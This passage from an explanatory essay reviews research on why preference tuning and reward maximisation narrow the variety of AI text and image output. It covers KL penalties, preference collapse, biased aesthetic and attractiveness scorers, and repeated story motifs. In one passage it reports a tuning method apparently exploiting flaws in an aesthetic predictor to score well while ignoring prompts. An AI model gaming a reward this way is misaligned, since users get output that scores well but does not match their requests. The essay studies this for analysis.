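The $\beta = 1$ case in the story example matched the judges' preferences only because the starting model used both styles equally. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) base their criticism on this condition in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They treat the reward model's preferences as the right target, so a 60/40 split among judges should produce a 60/40 split in output. Without a penalty, even a 51/49 split would make the model give the majority's answer every time. The KL penalty prevents this, but it also carries over any imbalance in the starting model.

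The effect is large even in the story example, where 60% of judges prefer style A. The table shows how often the tuned model would use style A for different starting shares of that style.

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 87% | 37% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

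A strong penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting model's habits, so a style that most judges prefer stays at 1.5% of outputs if the starting model hardly ever used it. When the penalty is weak, the tuned model uses the majority's preferred style almost all the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the starting model is so imbalanced that the tuned model practically ignores one side of the preferences.

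To check whether such imbalances occur, they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older open models, and compared the answers' probabilities. In most pairs, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

This is weak evidence about styles. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest length as a possible cause. But a style's probability is the combined probability of all the answers written in it, and there are far more possible long answers than short ones. A starting model could therefore use a wordy style half the time even if each wordy answer were a million times less likely than a typical terse one.

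Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. With the right weight, the optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and doesn't depend on the starting model. Applied to all text, this method fails because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the bonus encourages the model to produce them. When they trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text that was likely enough under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

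They tested the modified method on a public dataset of human preferences, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They measured the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, the mismatch fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the modified method, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68.

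After the modified training, Llama's output matched preferences better but was less varied by the paper's own measure, entropy, which was 0.79 compared with 1.05 after standard RLHF. Entropy was also lower than under standard RLHF in every other setting tested. The answers became more than twice as long, which complicates the comparison. Standard RLHF with $\beta = 1$ had barely changed the starting model (the KL divergence was 0.01), so most of the original mismatch must have come from that model. This supports the claim that the KL penalty preserves old imbalances, but it doesn't show that reward maximisation creates new ones.

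### Scoring one output at a time

Both arguments so far depend on the size of $\beta$ or on the starting model. A more basic limitation is that the reward scores each answer separately, so repeating an answer doesn't lower its score. The average reward is a sum with one term per answer, so moving probability from B to A changes it only in proportion to the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, a model that always gives A gets the same average reward as one that alternates. If A scores even slightly higher, always giving A gets the highest average reward.

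Always writing in the most popular style may be the right policy when each user wants one answer. Suppose 60% of users like only style A and 40% like only style B. A model that always uses A satisfies 60% of them. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, matching the split in preferences, satisfies only 52% ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). But if each user sees two stories, one in each style gives everyone a story they like, while two in style A still satisfy only 60%. A reward can reflect that benefit only if it depends on both stories together.

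Better judges of single answers wouldn't stop output from narrowing, because even if the reward were for originality, the model would do best by repeating whichever answer scored as most original. Schapiro and colleagues' word-list test has the same weakness.

The KL penalty does depend on the whole distribution of answers, but it measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model, not how varied its answers are. A model that starts out repetitive is not penalised for staying that way.

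### How one kind of image drives out the others

GRPO might seem to avoid this limitation because it compares each image with others made from the same prompt. But it compares only their scores, so an image gets no credit for looking different from the rest. Liu and colleagues, who developed DiverseGRPO, describe what follows by dividing a model's possible images into kinds, such as different compositions or styles. If kind $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the output and an average reward $\bar r_k$, its share changes during training according to

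$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the images. Biologists use the same equation for competing populations. Kinds with above-average rewards grow, which raises the average, so kinds that used to be good enough start to shrink. Eventually, only the highest-scoring kind survives.

This simplified account assumes that each kind's average reward stays fixed, but training also changes the images within each kind. It also leaves out the KL penalty. Kinds with exactly equal rewards would keep their relative shares.

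Liu and colleagues' solution gives a larger bonus to images in smaller clusters. For each prompt, their method clusters the generated images by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n$ is the size of the image's cluster. If 16 images fall into clusters of 12 and 4, each image in the larger cluster gets a bonus of 1.15 and each image in the smaller one gets 2. The method also replaces the usual KL penalty with a stronger constraint on the first few steps of generation, where most of the variety arises, and leaves later steps unconstrained.

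They compared this with ordinary GRPO on two open image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. With PickScore as the reward, the average perceptual difference between images on Stable Diffusion was 0.152 with their method and 0.128 with ordinary GRPO. On FLUX, it was 0.158 and 0.138. PickScore was also slightly higher with their method, at 0.884 compared with 0.881 on Stable Diffusion, so the extra variety didn't reduce quality by that measure. With ordinary GRPO, the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute" produced nearly the same expression and viewpoint each time.

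The experiment supports the idea that the reward's design matters, because adding the cluster bonus increased variety beyond what the early-step constraint achieved alone. However, Liu and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO without its KL penalty because, they said, the penalty slowed the improvement in quality too much. The comparison is therefore with unpenalised training, and a well-chosen penalty might have narrowed the gap in variety.

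### Chasing an aesthetic score

Aesthetic scores are a harsher test, because the predictor usually scores the picture without its prompt. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a widely used open model, and tracked how varied the images were and how well they matched their prompts as the score rose. ReFL and DRaFT, two existing methods that train directly on the gradient of the score, reached high aesthetic scores, but variety and prompt-matching both dropped sharply. DDPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, lost variety quickly without reaching comparable scores.

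These methods had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues included a penalty in every method and limited how often each could query the aesthetic predictor. The figures are averages over three runs. SEIKO is an existing method and SQDF is their own, each with two ways of encouraging exploration. ImageReward is a learned score that takes the prompt into account.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Perceptual diversity |
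|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

A model can earn a high reward and still produce varied images, although adding a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that variety. SEIKO-Bootstrap and SQDF-Bootstrap reached almost the same aesthetic score, yet SQDF-Bootstrap's images were more than twice as diverse. SEIKO-Bootstrap's low ImageReward score suggests that it was exploiting flaws in the aesthetic predictor, producing pictures that scored well but matched the prompt poorly. Some of the variety lost in practice may therefore come from this over-optimisation, which better training can reduce, rather than from pursuing a high score in itself.

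SQDF gives the reward less weight in the early steps of generation. When Kang and colleagues removed this reduction, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost much more variety. They had justified the reduction by arguing that early steps have little influence on the final image, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that those steps account for most of the variety. Still, in both methods, limiting the reward's influence on the early steps helped preserve variety.

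### Rewarding several targets separately

A developer who knows which kinds of variety are missing can write them into the reward. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called MultiMaxPO. The developer lists the target kinds, such as seven colours, and every image gets a separate score for each. The method finds the highest score for each colour in a set of images and adds these scores together. A second red picture adds nothing for redness unless it is redder than the first, so a blue one raises the total more.

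Whether a reward favours variety can depend on whether it scores images one at a time or as a set. Suppose every image is either red or blue, and a set earns one point for each colour it contains. With one image per set, the score is always 1, however often the model produces each colour. With two images per set, a model that always produces red averages 1, a model that produces red 90% of the time averages 1.18, and an even split averages 1.5. Onoda and colleagues prove that an even split is the unique optimum for any set size above one, provided that the kinds of image are mutually exclusive, their weights are equal and there is no KL penalty.

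They first tried the method on an artificial problem with nine kinds of output, where the share of the rarest kind rose from 1% to 11%, about an even share. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with seven colour scores calculated directly from the pixels. For each test prompt, they generated 12 images, took the best score for each colour, and averaged these scores. The average was 0.236 for the untuned model, 0.227 for GRPO with each image scored separately, and 0.370 for MultiMaxPO.

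The main experiment measured the apparent race of people in generated images. Onoda and colleagues trained the model on 1,080 prompts about people and tested it on 200 prompts naming occupations, with 16 images for each. Their measure equals 1 when five perceived racial categories appear equally often across all the images. According to FairFace, a classifier not used in training, the untuned model scored 0.494 and ordinary GRPO scored 0.521. A reward based on counting the images in each category reached 0.561, and MultiMaxPO reached 0.771. PickScore rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793. The gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where the FairFace score rose from 0.387 to 0.581.

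A model's pictures can be balanced overall while each user still sees little variety. All five categories appeared together in only 19% of the 16-image sets from the tuned Stable Diffusion model, up from 9% before tuning. If a model picked categories evenly at random, 86% of sets would include all five. Much of the improvement in overall balance must therefore have come from different occupations showing different groups, rather than from each occupation showing all of them.

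The method also works only for kinds of variety that someone has thought to list and can score automatically. It can make a rare kind of output more common, but it can't introduce one the model never produces. All the evaluations were automatic, so people might see a smaller improvement than the classifiers measured.

### Ties, early stopping and collapse without reinforcement learning

An objection to the argument follows from the formula. If judges found several styles equally good, those styles would receive equal rewards, and tuning would not change their relative shares. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse, because any answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum.

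That guarantee is true but doesn't help users much. In the story example with $\beta = 0.1$, style B keeps a probability of under 2%, and the guarantee also holds for an answer that is $10^{43}$ times less likely than another. The point about ties is stronger, but learned reward models produce continuous scores, so exact ties should be rare. A small, consistent preference is enough to break a tie, and it could come from typicality bias, judges' tendency to choose the more familiar of two acceptable outputs. The test with the numbers 1 and 2 shows that even exact ties don't reliably preserve variety.

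Another objection is that $\pi^*$ describes where training would end, and developers often stop well before that. In Liu and colleagues' simplified equation, each kind's share after training for a time $t$ is proportional to its starting share times $e^{\bar r_k t}$. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ with $1/\beta$ replaced by $t$, so stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. In the story example, style A's share would be 60% at $t = 1$ and 98% at $t = 10$.

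So early stopping can preserve variety, but it gives up some of the reward that the developer was training for. Xiao and colleagues add that it can't remove the bias entirely, because training is still optimising for the wrong target. The image results are consistent with this, since variety falls gradually as the reward rises. How much variety a commercial model keeps depends on how far the developer took the training, which companies rarely disclose.

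The hardest objection to answer is that output can be narrow without any reinforcement learning. Strong guidance reduces the variety of generated images even when no reward is used. The image models that Onoda and colleagues used were already heavily skewed before their experiment, and ordinary GRPO changed the balance only slightly. DPO aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning, so collapse after DPO is consistent with the argument. Collapse after supervised fine-tuning would count against it, because a model that learned its demonstrations perfectly would reproduce their variety.

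Maximising a reward may be one of several causes of narrow output. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues provided early evidence for this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), which found that RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, also lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. Those findings concern models several generations old, and they don't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Determining that requires measurements at each stage of training.

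Even where the argument succeeds, it explains only why a model's output would narrow, not which style it would narrow to. The formula works the same way whichever style has the higher reward, so a model tuned by judges who disliked lighthouses would concentrate just as readily on something else.

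## The view that averaged taste sets the style

Maximising a reward concentrates a model's output on whichever style scores best. In preference tuning, the scores come from many people's pooled judgements. One explanation of the AI look, and of chatbots' agreeable prose, is that pooling favours work that few people dislike over work that some people love.

### How a style that nobody prefers can win

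Suppose three equally large groups of judges rate four styles out of ten. Each group gives its own favourite a 9 and the other two groups' favourites a 3. All three groups give the fourth style, a bland one, a 6. Each favourite averages 5, so the bland style has the highest average although no group ranks it first.

The bland style also wins head-to-head votes. When judges compare it with one group's favourite, that group votes for its favourite and the other two groups vote for the bland style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one vote gives the bland style a lead of about 0.69 points. Tuning with a weak KL penalty would amplify that lead until the favourites almost disappeared.

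The bland style can win votes even when its average rating is lower. If each group gave the others' favourites a 5, every favourite would average 6.3, above the bland style's 6. The bland style would still beat each favourite by two to one, because a vote doesn't show that one group prefers its favourite by three points while the other two prefer the bland style by only one. Much of the data for preference tuning consists of comparisons like these.

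Averaging judges' preferences doesn't always produce a bland winner. If one group makes up more than half of the judges, its favourite wins on both ratings and votes, and everyone else gets that group's taste. "Averaged taste" can therefore mean either a compromise that suits nobody perfectly or the taste of a majority. The two need different remedies, because recruiting a wider range of judges would reduce a majority's influence but could make a compromise blander.

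### A preference for the familiar

Averaging judges' tastes produces blandness only when the judges disagree. Typicality bias, their preference for the familiar, could narrow output even if they all had the same taste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the resulting loss of variety as a problem in the data, not only in the training algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They looked for the bias in human preference data by comparing equally correct answers. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result, annotators still tended to favour answers with a higher probability under base models. If the answers had differed in correctness, annotators might have favoured the more probable ones simply because they were more often correct.

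To see what such a bias would do, split the reward into an answer's quality $q(y)$ and a bonus for familiarity, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best possible tuned model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, tuning raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than one. Sampling at a low temperature does the same to individual tokens, but tuning does it to whole answers and makes the change part of the model.

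Even a tiny bias can matter. Suppose a starting model uses two equally good metaphors for time, a river in 60% of its outputs and a thief in 40%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the river's advantage in reward is only 0.04, so 51% of judges would choose it. After tuning with $\beta = 0.01$, the model would use the river in about 99% of its outputs.

Collecting more preferences from the same kind of judges wouldn't help, because even a reward model that estimated their preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias. Training a separate reward model for each user would solve the problem in the three-group example, but it might not help here if each user also leans towards the familiar.

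The main weakness of the evidence is that answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A base model also gives a higher probability to clear, grammatical prose than to clumsy prose, so some of the apparent taste for familiarity could be a taste for good writing. Correctness is also a poor control for fiction, where it hardly applies and where complaints about sameness are most common.

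### Reward models where tastes differ

Both explanations assume that reward models reproduce people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues tested how well they do so on open-ended requests, using 31,250 human judgements from their Hivemind study. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. The team compared these results with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four language models acting as judges. For another 56 language models, they used the probability each model gave to an answer as its score.

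All three kinds of score followed the human ratings less closely when raters considered the answers about equally good, and when they disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues argue that this affects training. Two answers can have the same average rating because they please different people. If the reward model scores one higher anyway, training will favour it even though raters, on average, did not prefer it.

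The scores in the Hivemind results depart from the human average, so some of a house style may come from errors in the reward model that no group of judges would endorse. This problem differs from the one in the three-group example, where the bland style wins even when the reward model matches the judges perfectly.

However, even a perfect reward model would appear to do worse on these subsets. Answers of similar quality have less real variation to predict, while the chance error in an average of 25 ratings remains. Suppose that error is typically 0.25 points. If the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, a reward model that knew them exactly would correlate at 0.92 with the measured averages. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.71.

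The test of disagreement on single answers also used small samples, covering the 15 to 120 most disputed of 750 answers (2% to 16%). The drop is still a reason to distrust reward models on contested answers, but its size overstates how much worse they are.

### Whose pictures the LAION filter keeps

In image generation, researchers can examine the scores more directly because several of the scoring models are public. One is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. LAION used it to select a collection of images, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that collection.

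In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used the predictor to score 249,351 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They focused on which works scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high-quality" images.

Only 177 of the museum's images reached the threshold. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the images. None came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

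The museum comparison does not separate the effects of culture and medium, because those departments hold many three-dimensional objects, and a photograph of a pot is a different kind of picture from a landscape painting. The WikiArt results are easier to interpret.

| WikiArt category | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 5.97 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 634 | 5.87 |
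| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 0 | 4.96 |
| Edouard Cortès (Paris street scenes) | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

The threshold can exclude almost all of a style that scores only modestly lower than others. The median scores for realism and abstract expressionism are less than a point apart, yet hundreds of realist paintings pass and no abstract expressionist ones do. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those that pass.

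In LAION's own dataset, many of the images that pass come from sites such as DeviantArt and 500px, where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. Images whose captions mention women pass more often than expected by chance, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people pass less often.

Taylor and colleagues also traced where the predictor's standards came from. About 60% of the images used to train it came from an English-language photography competition site, where the median image had 201 votes. The other 40% came from two collections in which the median image had a single rating. One collection had 294 raters, mostly AI enthusiasts, and the other had 18. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone and included each collection once because that best suited his "subjective taste".

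So the predictor better supports the claim that a small group's taste can spread than the claim that averaging makes taste bland. But averaging did discard information about how much the competition voters disagreed. The researchers who first collected the votes found that photographs with the widest spread of votes tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only each photograph's average, so a picture that half the voters loved and half hated had the same target score as one that everyone found acceptable.

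The audit shows what the filter selects, but not how that selection changes the pictures a generator makes. Measuring the effect would require training the same generator with and without the filter. The filter's influence on current models is also uncertain, because developers have become reluctant to disclose their training data.

### When the user asks for something ugly

A biased filter would matter less if users could overrule it by asking for something else. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues tested whether reward models and generators allow this. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. They then gave both versions to ten image generators.

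The reward models had to pick which of two pictures better matched the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its choices closely matched human choices in a validation test. In a second test, the team edited smiling faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then checked whether the reward models scored the edited face higher when the prompt called for that emotion.

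| Scorer | Requested flaws | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3, a recent human-preference score, scored below chance on all four tests. BLIP, a model that only measures how well a picture matches a text, did far better, so the task wasn't too difficult for an automatic scorer. Preference training doesn't always do this much damage: PickScore, which is also trained on human preferences, reached 85% on the requested flaws, compared with 91% for CLIP, another image–text matching model.

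The published figures imply that the flawed picture was the correct answer in nearly every pair, so a model that generally scored flawed pictures higher would have been very accurate. That probably doesn't explain BLIP's result, since BLIP also matched about 10,000 paintings to their captions with an average score of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the team shuffled the captions.

Photographs gave a clearer result. Guo and colleagues selected 2,928 with deliberate effects, such as blur and film grain, from a photography site. For each, they generated a clean image from a description that omitted the effect. When the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 still scored the clean image an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

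Generators tuned towards such scores can also fail to produce what the user asks for. One example is DanceFlux, a version of Flux tuned partly on HPSv2.1, an earlier score in the same series. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. It could produce happy faces on request but failed on most of the negative emotions. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore made prettier pictures than its base model, but its success rate on the rewritten prompts wasn't significantly lower.

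HPSv3's training data may explain its severity. Its raters, 89% of them aged 18 to 40, had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and its developers kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence among the raters. In the three-group example, every vote between the bland style and a favourite splits two to one, so this rule would discard all those pairs. It would keep pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as a sharp picture against an accidentally blurred one. A model trained on those pairs could easily learn that all blur is bad. Guo and colleagues criticise the filter for discarding disagreement, but they didn't measure its effect by retraining the model without it.

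### Attractive faces

One bias, a preference for attractive faces, can be traced from individual judges to finished pictures. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told participants that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, although half were real photographs. Each of the 47 participants in the final sample ranked 20 sets of four faces, then rated every face for attractiveness from 0 to 100.

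The researchers compared the two real photographs within each set, since these should be equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the face they considered more attractive higher, both when asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) and when asked to judge fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018), though the bias was smaller in the second case.

The attractiveness ratings came after the rankings, so the influence could run in both directions. Someone who liked a picture for its lighting might then rate the face as more attractive. This part of the study is therefore stronger evidence of an association than of a cause.

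The team then simulated a leaderboard. Public image leaderboards convert users' votes for the better of two pictures into Elo ratings. In 10,000 simulated runs based on the participants' choices, attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, or roughly two-thirds of the votes. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 Elo points. Their advantage in attractiveness was also smaller, at 9.8 points compared with 33.8, so one would expect a smaller lead. Nobody has measured the effect on a live leaderboard, where most prompts aren't for faces.

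To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, producing 16,000 images. Five of the seven models they tested had learned from human preferences between images. In four of those (PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3), attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did (0.49 to 0.68). In the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30.

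Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for either control model, CLIP or the LAION predictor. Mannering and colleagues treat both as free of human-preference data, but that isn't quite right for the LAION predictor, which was trained on human ratings, according to Taylor and colleagues. The predictor's result suggests that human ratings of pictures don't always produce a strong attractiveness bias, and that the choice of pictures and what raters are asked may matter.

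The bias is weaker in more ordinary conditions. On real photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness. On faces from FLUX.2, a recent generator, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.19 across four preference models.

Optimising for a preference score can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the image's score on HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences. With the generator PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the score is supposed to depend partly on how well a picture matches its prompt. Tuning generators on preference scores also made their faces younger and more female. These measurements rely on a classifier trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, so they reflect one narrow idea of attractiveness.

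Developers can also reduce the bias after training. Subtracting an estimate of its effect from HPSv3's scores lowered the correlation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces from 0.33 to 0.09. This method only works for biases that developers know about, and many preferences have never been audited.

### Who rates, and what they are asked

ImageReward may have been less biased than the other preference models partly because of how its rating task was worded. Its instructions covered fidelity, prompt-matching and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste than in the other datasets. Raters also described and scored each picture before ranking, which may have slowed them down. But ImageReward differs from the other models in many ways, so the wording experiment with the 47 participants is better evidence that instructions matter.

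For text models, the best-known argument about raters concerns the word "delve", which early ChatGPT used unusually often. A popular explanation is that AI companies hired annotators in African countries where the word is more common in formal English, and that these annotators passed their dialect on to the model by writing demonstrations in it or preferring answers that used it.

This is possible but hard to check, because companies seldom publish who rated what. People in a country may also use a word often without rewarding it when they compare two answers. A good test would look for many words typical of the dialect, since a single match could be a coincidence. GPT-4o also uses "camaraderie" and "palpable" heavily, and a general taste for elevated prose might explain all three words without any reference to dialect. A model's overuse of a word doesn't have to come from human raters either,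 as OpenAI's goblins showed.

Length and formatting are more plausible examples of a broad preference. A rater comparing many answers may take a longer one to be more thorough, and headings and bullet points make an answer look organised at a glance. These small advantages could add up over thousands of comparisons, even though the same raters might tire of the style after seeing it many times.

### Companies that choose a look

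Some house styles are deliberate. Midjourney, an image service known for its dramatic pictures, applies its own aesthetic by default and lets users strengthen or weaken it. Its look is partly a product decision, so averaged public taste would not fully explain it.

Krea argued for deliberate taste when it and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, 2025). A blog post about the release, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), describes the "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur, and says developers had mostly focused on correctness rather than aesthetics. Black Forest Labs called the new model "opinionated".

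According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, which summarises Krea's findings, mixing different aesthetic preferences produced bland compromises and brought back the AI look. Krea instead tuned the model towards one clear artistic direction, using fewer than a million carefully chosen images. In terms of the three-group example, Krea chose one group's favourite and accepted that other people may dislike it.

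Krea has a commercial interest in this account, but Guo and colleagues' test offers some independent support. FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for unattractive images better than any other Flux model they tested, even though it had also been preference-tuned. They suggest that Krea's narrower taste may have preserved some flexibility, or that the model may have benefited from starting with a rawer version of Flux and receiving only light tuning, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

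An opinionated model can still lack variety, since it can repeat its look as often as a bland model does. Krea has since changed its emphasis. When it introduced Krea 2, the company complained that most image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice" (Krea, 2026). Lee and colleagues describe the newer model as a way to explore many styles, with a system that lets users set the look with reference images.

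Competition may push companies in the other direction. On a leaderboard with the three groups of judges, a bland model would win two-thirds of its votes against any opinionated one, so companies could arrive at the same style without copying one another. But a distinctive style may not be a severe handicap in practice. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks among the top ten models on a public text-to-image leaderboard.

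### Whether a default has to be bland

A good defence of the bland style is that it is the best choice for a company that knows nothing about its users. A user who types "a cat on a sofa" hasn't expressed a taste, so the model has to choose a style for them. In the three-group example, the bland style gives every user a picture they would score 6. Picking one of the three favourites at random gives an average score of 5, and two-thirds of users get a picture they would score 3.

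Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but they object when it does so despite a user saying what they want. Someone who asks for their favourite style would score the result 9, so giving them the bland one instead lowers their score by three points and benefits nobody. The case for a shared default doesn't justify DanceFlux producing cheerful faces when prompted for anger, or a reward that turns a requested unattractive face into an attractive one.

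Guo and colleagues reject the possible defence that the requested qualities are mostly technical faults that a good generator should avoid. They say that only lack of clarity could count as a fault among the qualities they tested, and that photographers often blur pictures on purpose. They also found that Google's Nano Banana could produce both conventionally attractive and deliberately unattractive pictures, so a model can have a pleasing default and still follow explicit requests.

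They also argue that users gradually adapt their taste to the model's, an effect they call "reversed alignment". Their experiments tested only models, so checking this prediction would require following users over time.

Averaged taste explains ignored requests less convincingly in text models than in image models. The models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested kept repeating character names after being told to avoid clichéd ones. It is hard to believe that raters comparing stories consistently chose the one whose heroine was called Elara, and a preference for familiar names should have favoured names that more people have.

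## The view that training data and recycled model output set the style

If the judges didn't favour the name Elara, models may have learned it from their training examples. Developers often use other models to write those examples, so a habit could also pass from one company's chatbot to another's.

### Counting lighthouses

Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace such habits to their source. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. A language model then extracted the names, settings and occupations from every story. The researchers dropped words that fewer than half of the models used, then applied a statistical cut-off to find the most common of those left.

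The final list had 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

People rarely write such stories. Among 272,600 human-written stories from a Reddit forum, only 235 (0.09%) mentioned a lighthouse and 50 mentioned an Elias. Some difference was inevitable, since Hamilton and Mimno chose these words because they were common in the models' stories. The Reddit writers were also responding to specific ideas rather than a bare request for a story. But neither problem plausibly explains why the models mentioned lighthouses almost 600 times as often.

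All four models tend to use a lighthouse in their stories, which fits Hamilton and Mimno's claim that there is little difference between the models. But the models differ in the names they use. "Elias" makes up 10,752 of every million words in Gemini's stories and 9 in Claude's. GPT-5.4 Mini tends to use "Mara", and OLMo tends to use "Elara".

Poems show a similar mix of habits common to all models and habits specific to some. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that every model tested used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of any other model's. Shared data might explain why "light" and lighthouses are so common across models, but it can't easily explain why the most common name differs from model to model.

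### What OLMo learned from

Of the four models, only OLMo has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data and compared it with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table shows how often some of the words appear per million words of each kind of text.

| Word | Published novels | Web fiction in base training | Stories in tuning data | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
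| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

OLMo could well have got the name Elara from its tuning data, where it is 90 times as common as in web fiction. OLMo then uses the name 61 times as often as the tuning stories do. Tuning data is a much weaker explanation for "lighthouse". The word is only about twice as common in the tuning stories as in web fiction, but OLMo uses it 194 times as often as the tuning stories do. "Keeper" is rarer in the tuning stories than in web fiction.

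In total, the tuning data contained 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them used any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, but the difference is too small to matter.)

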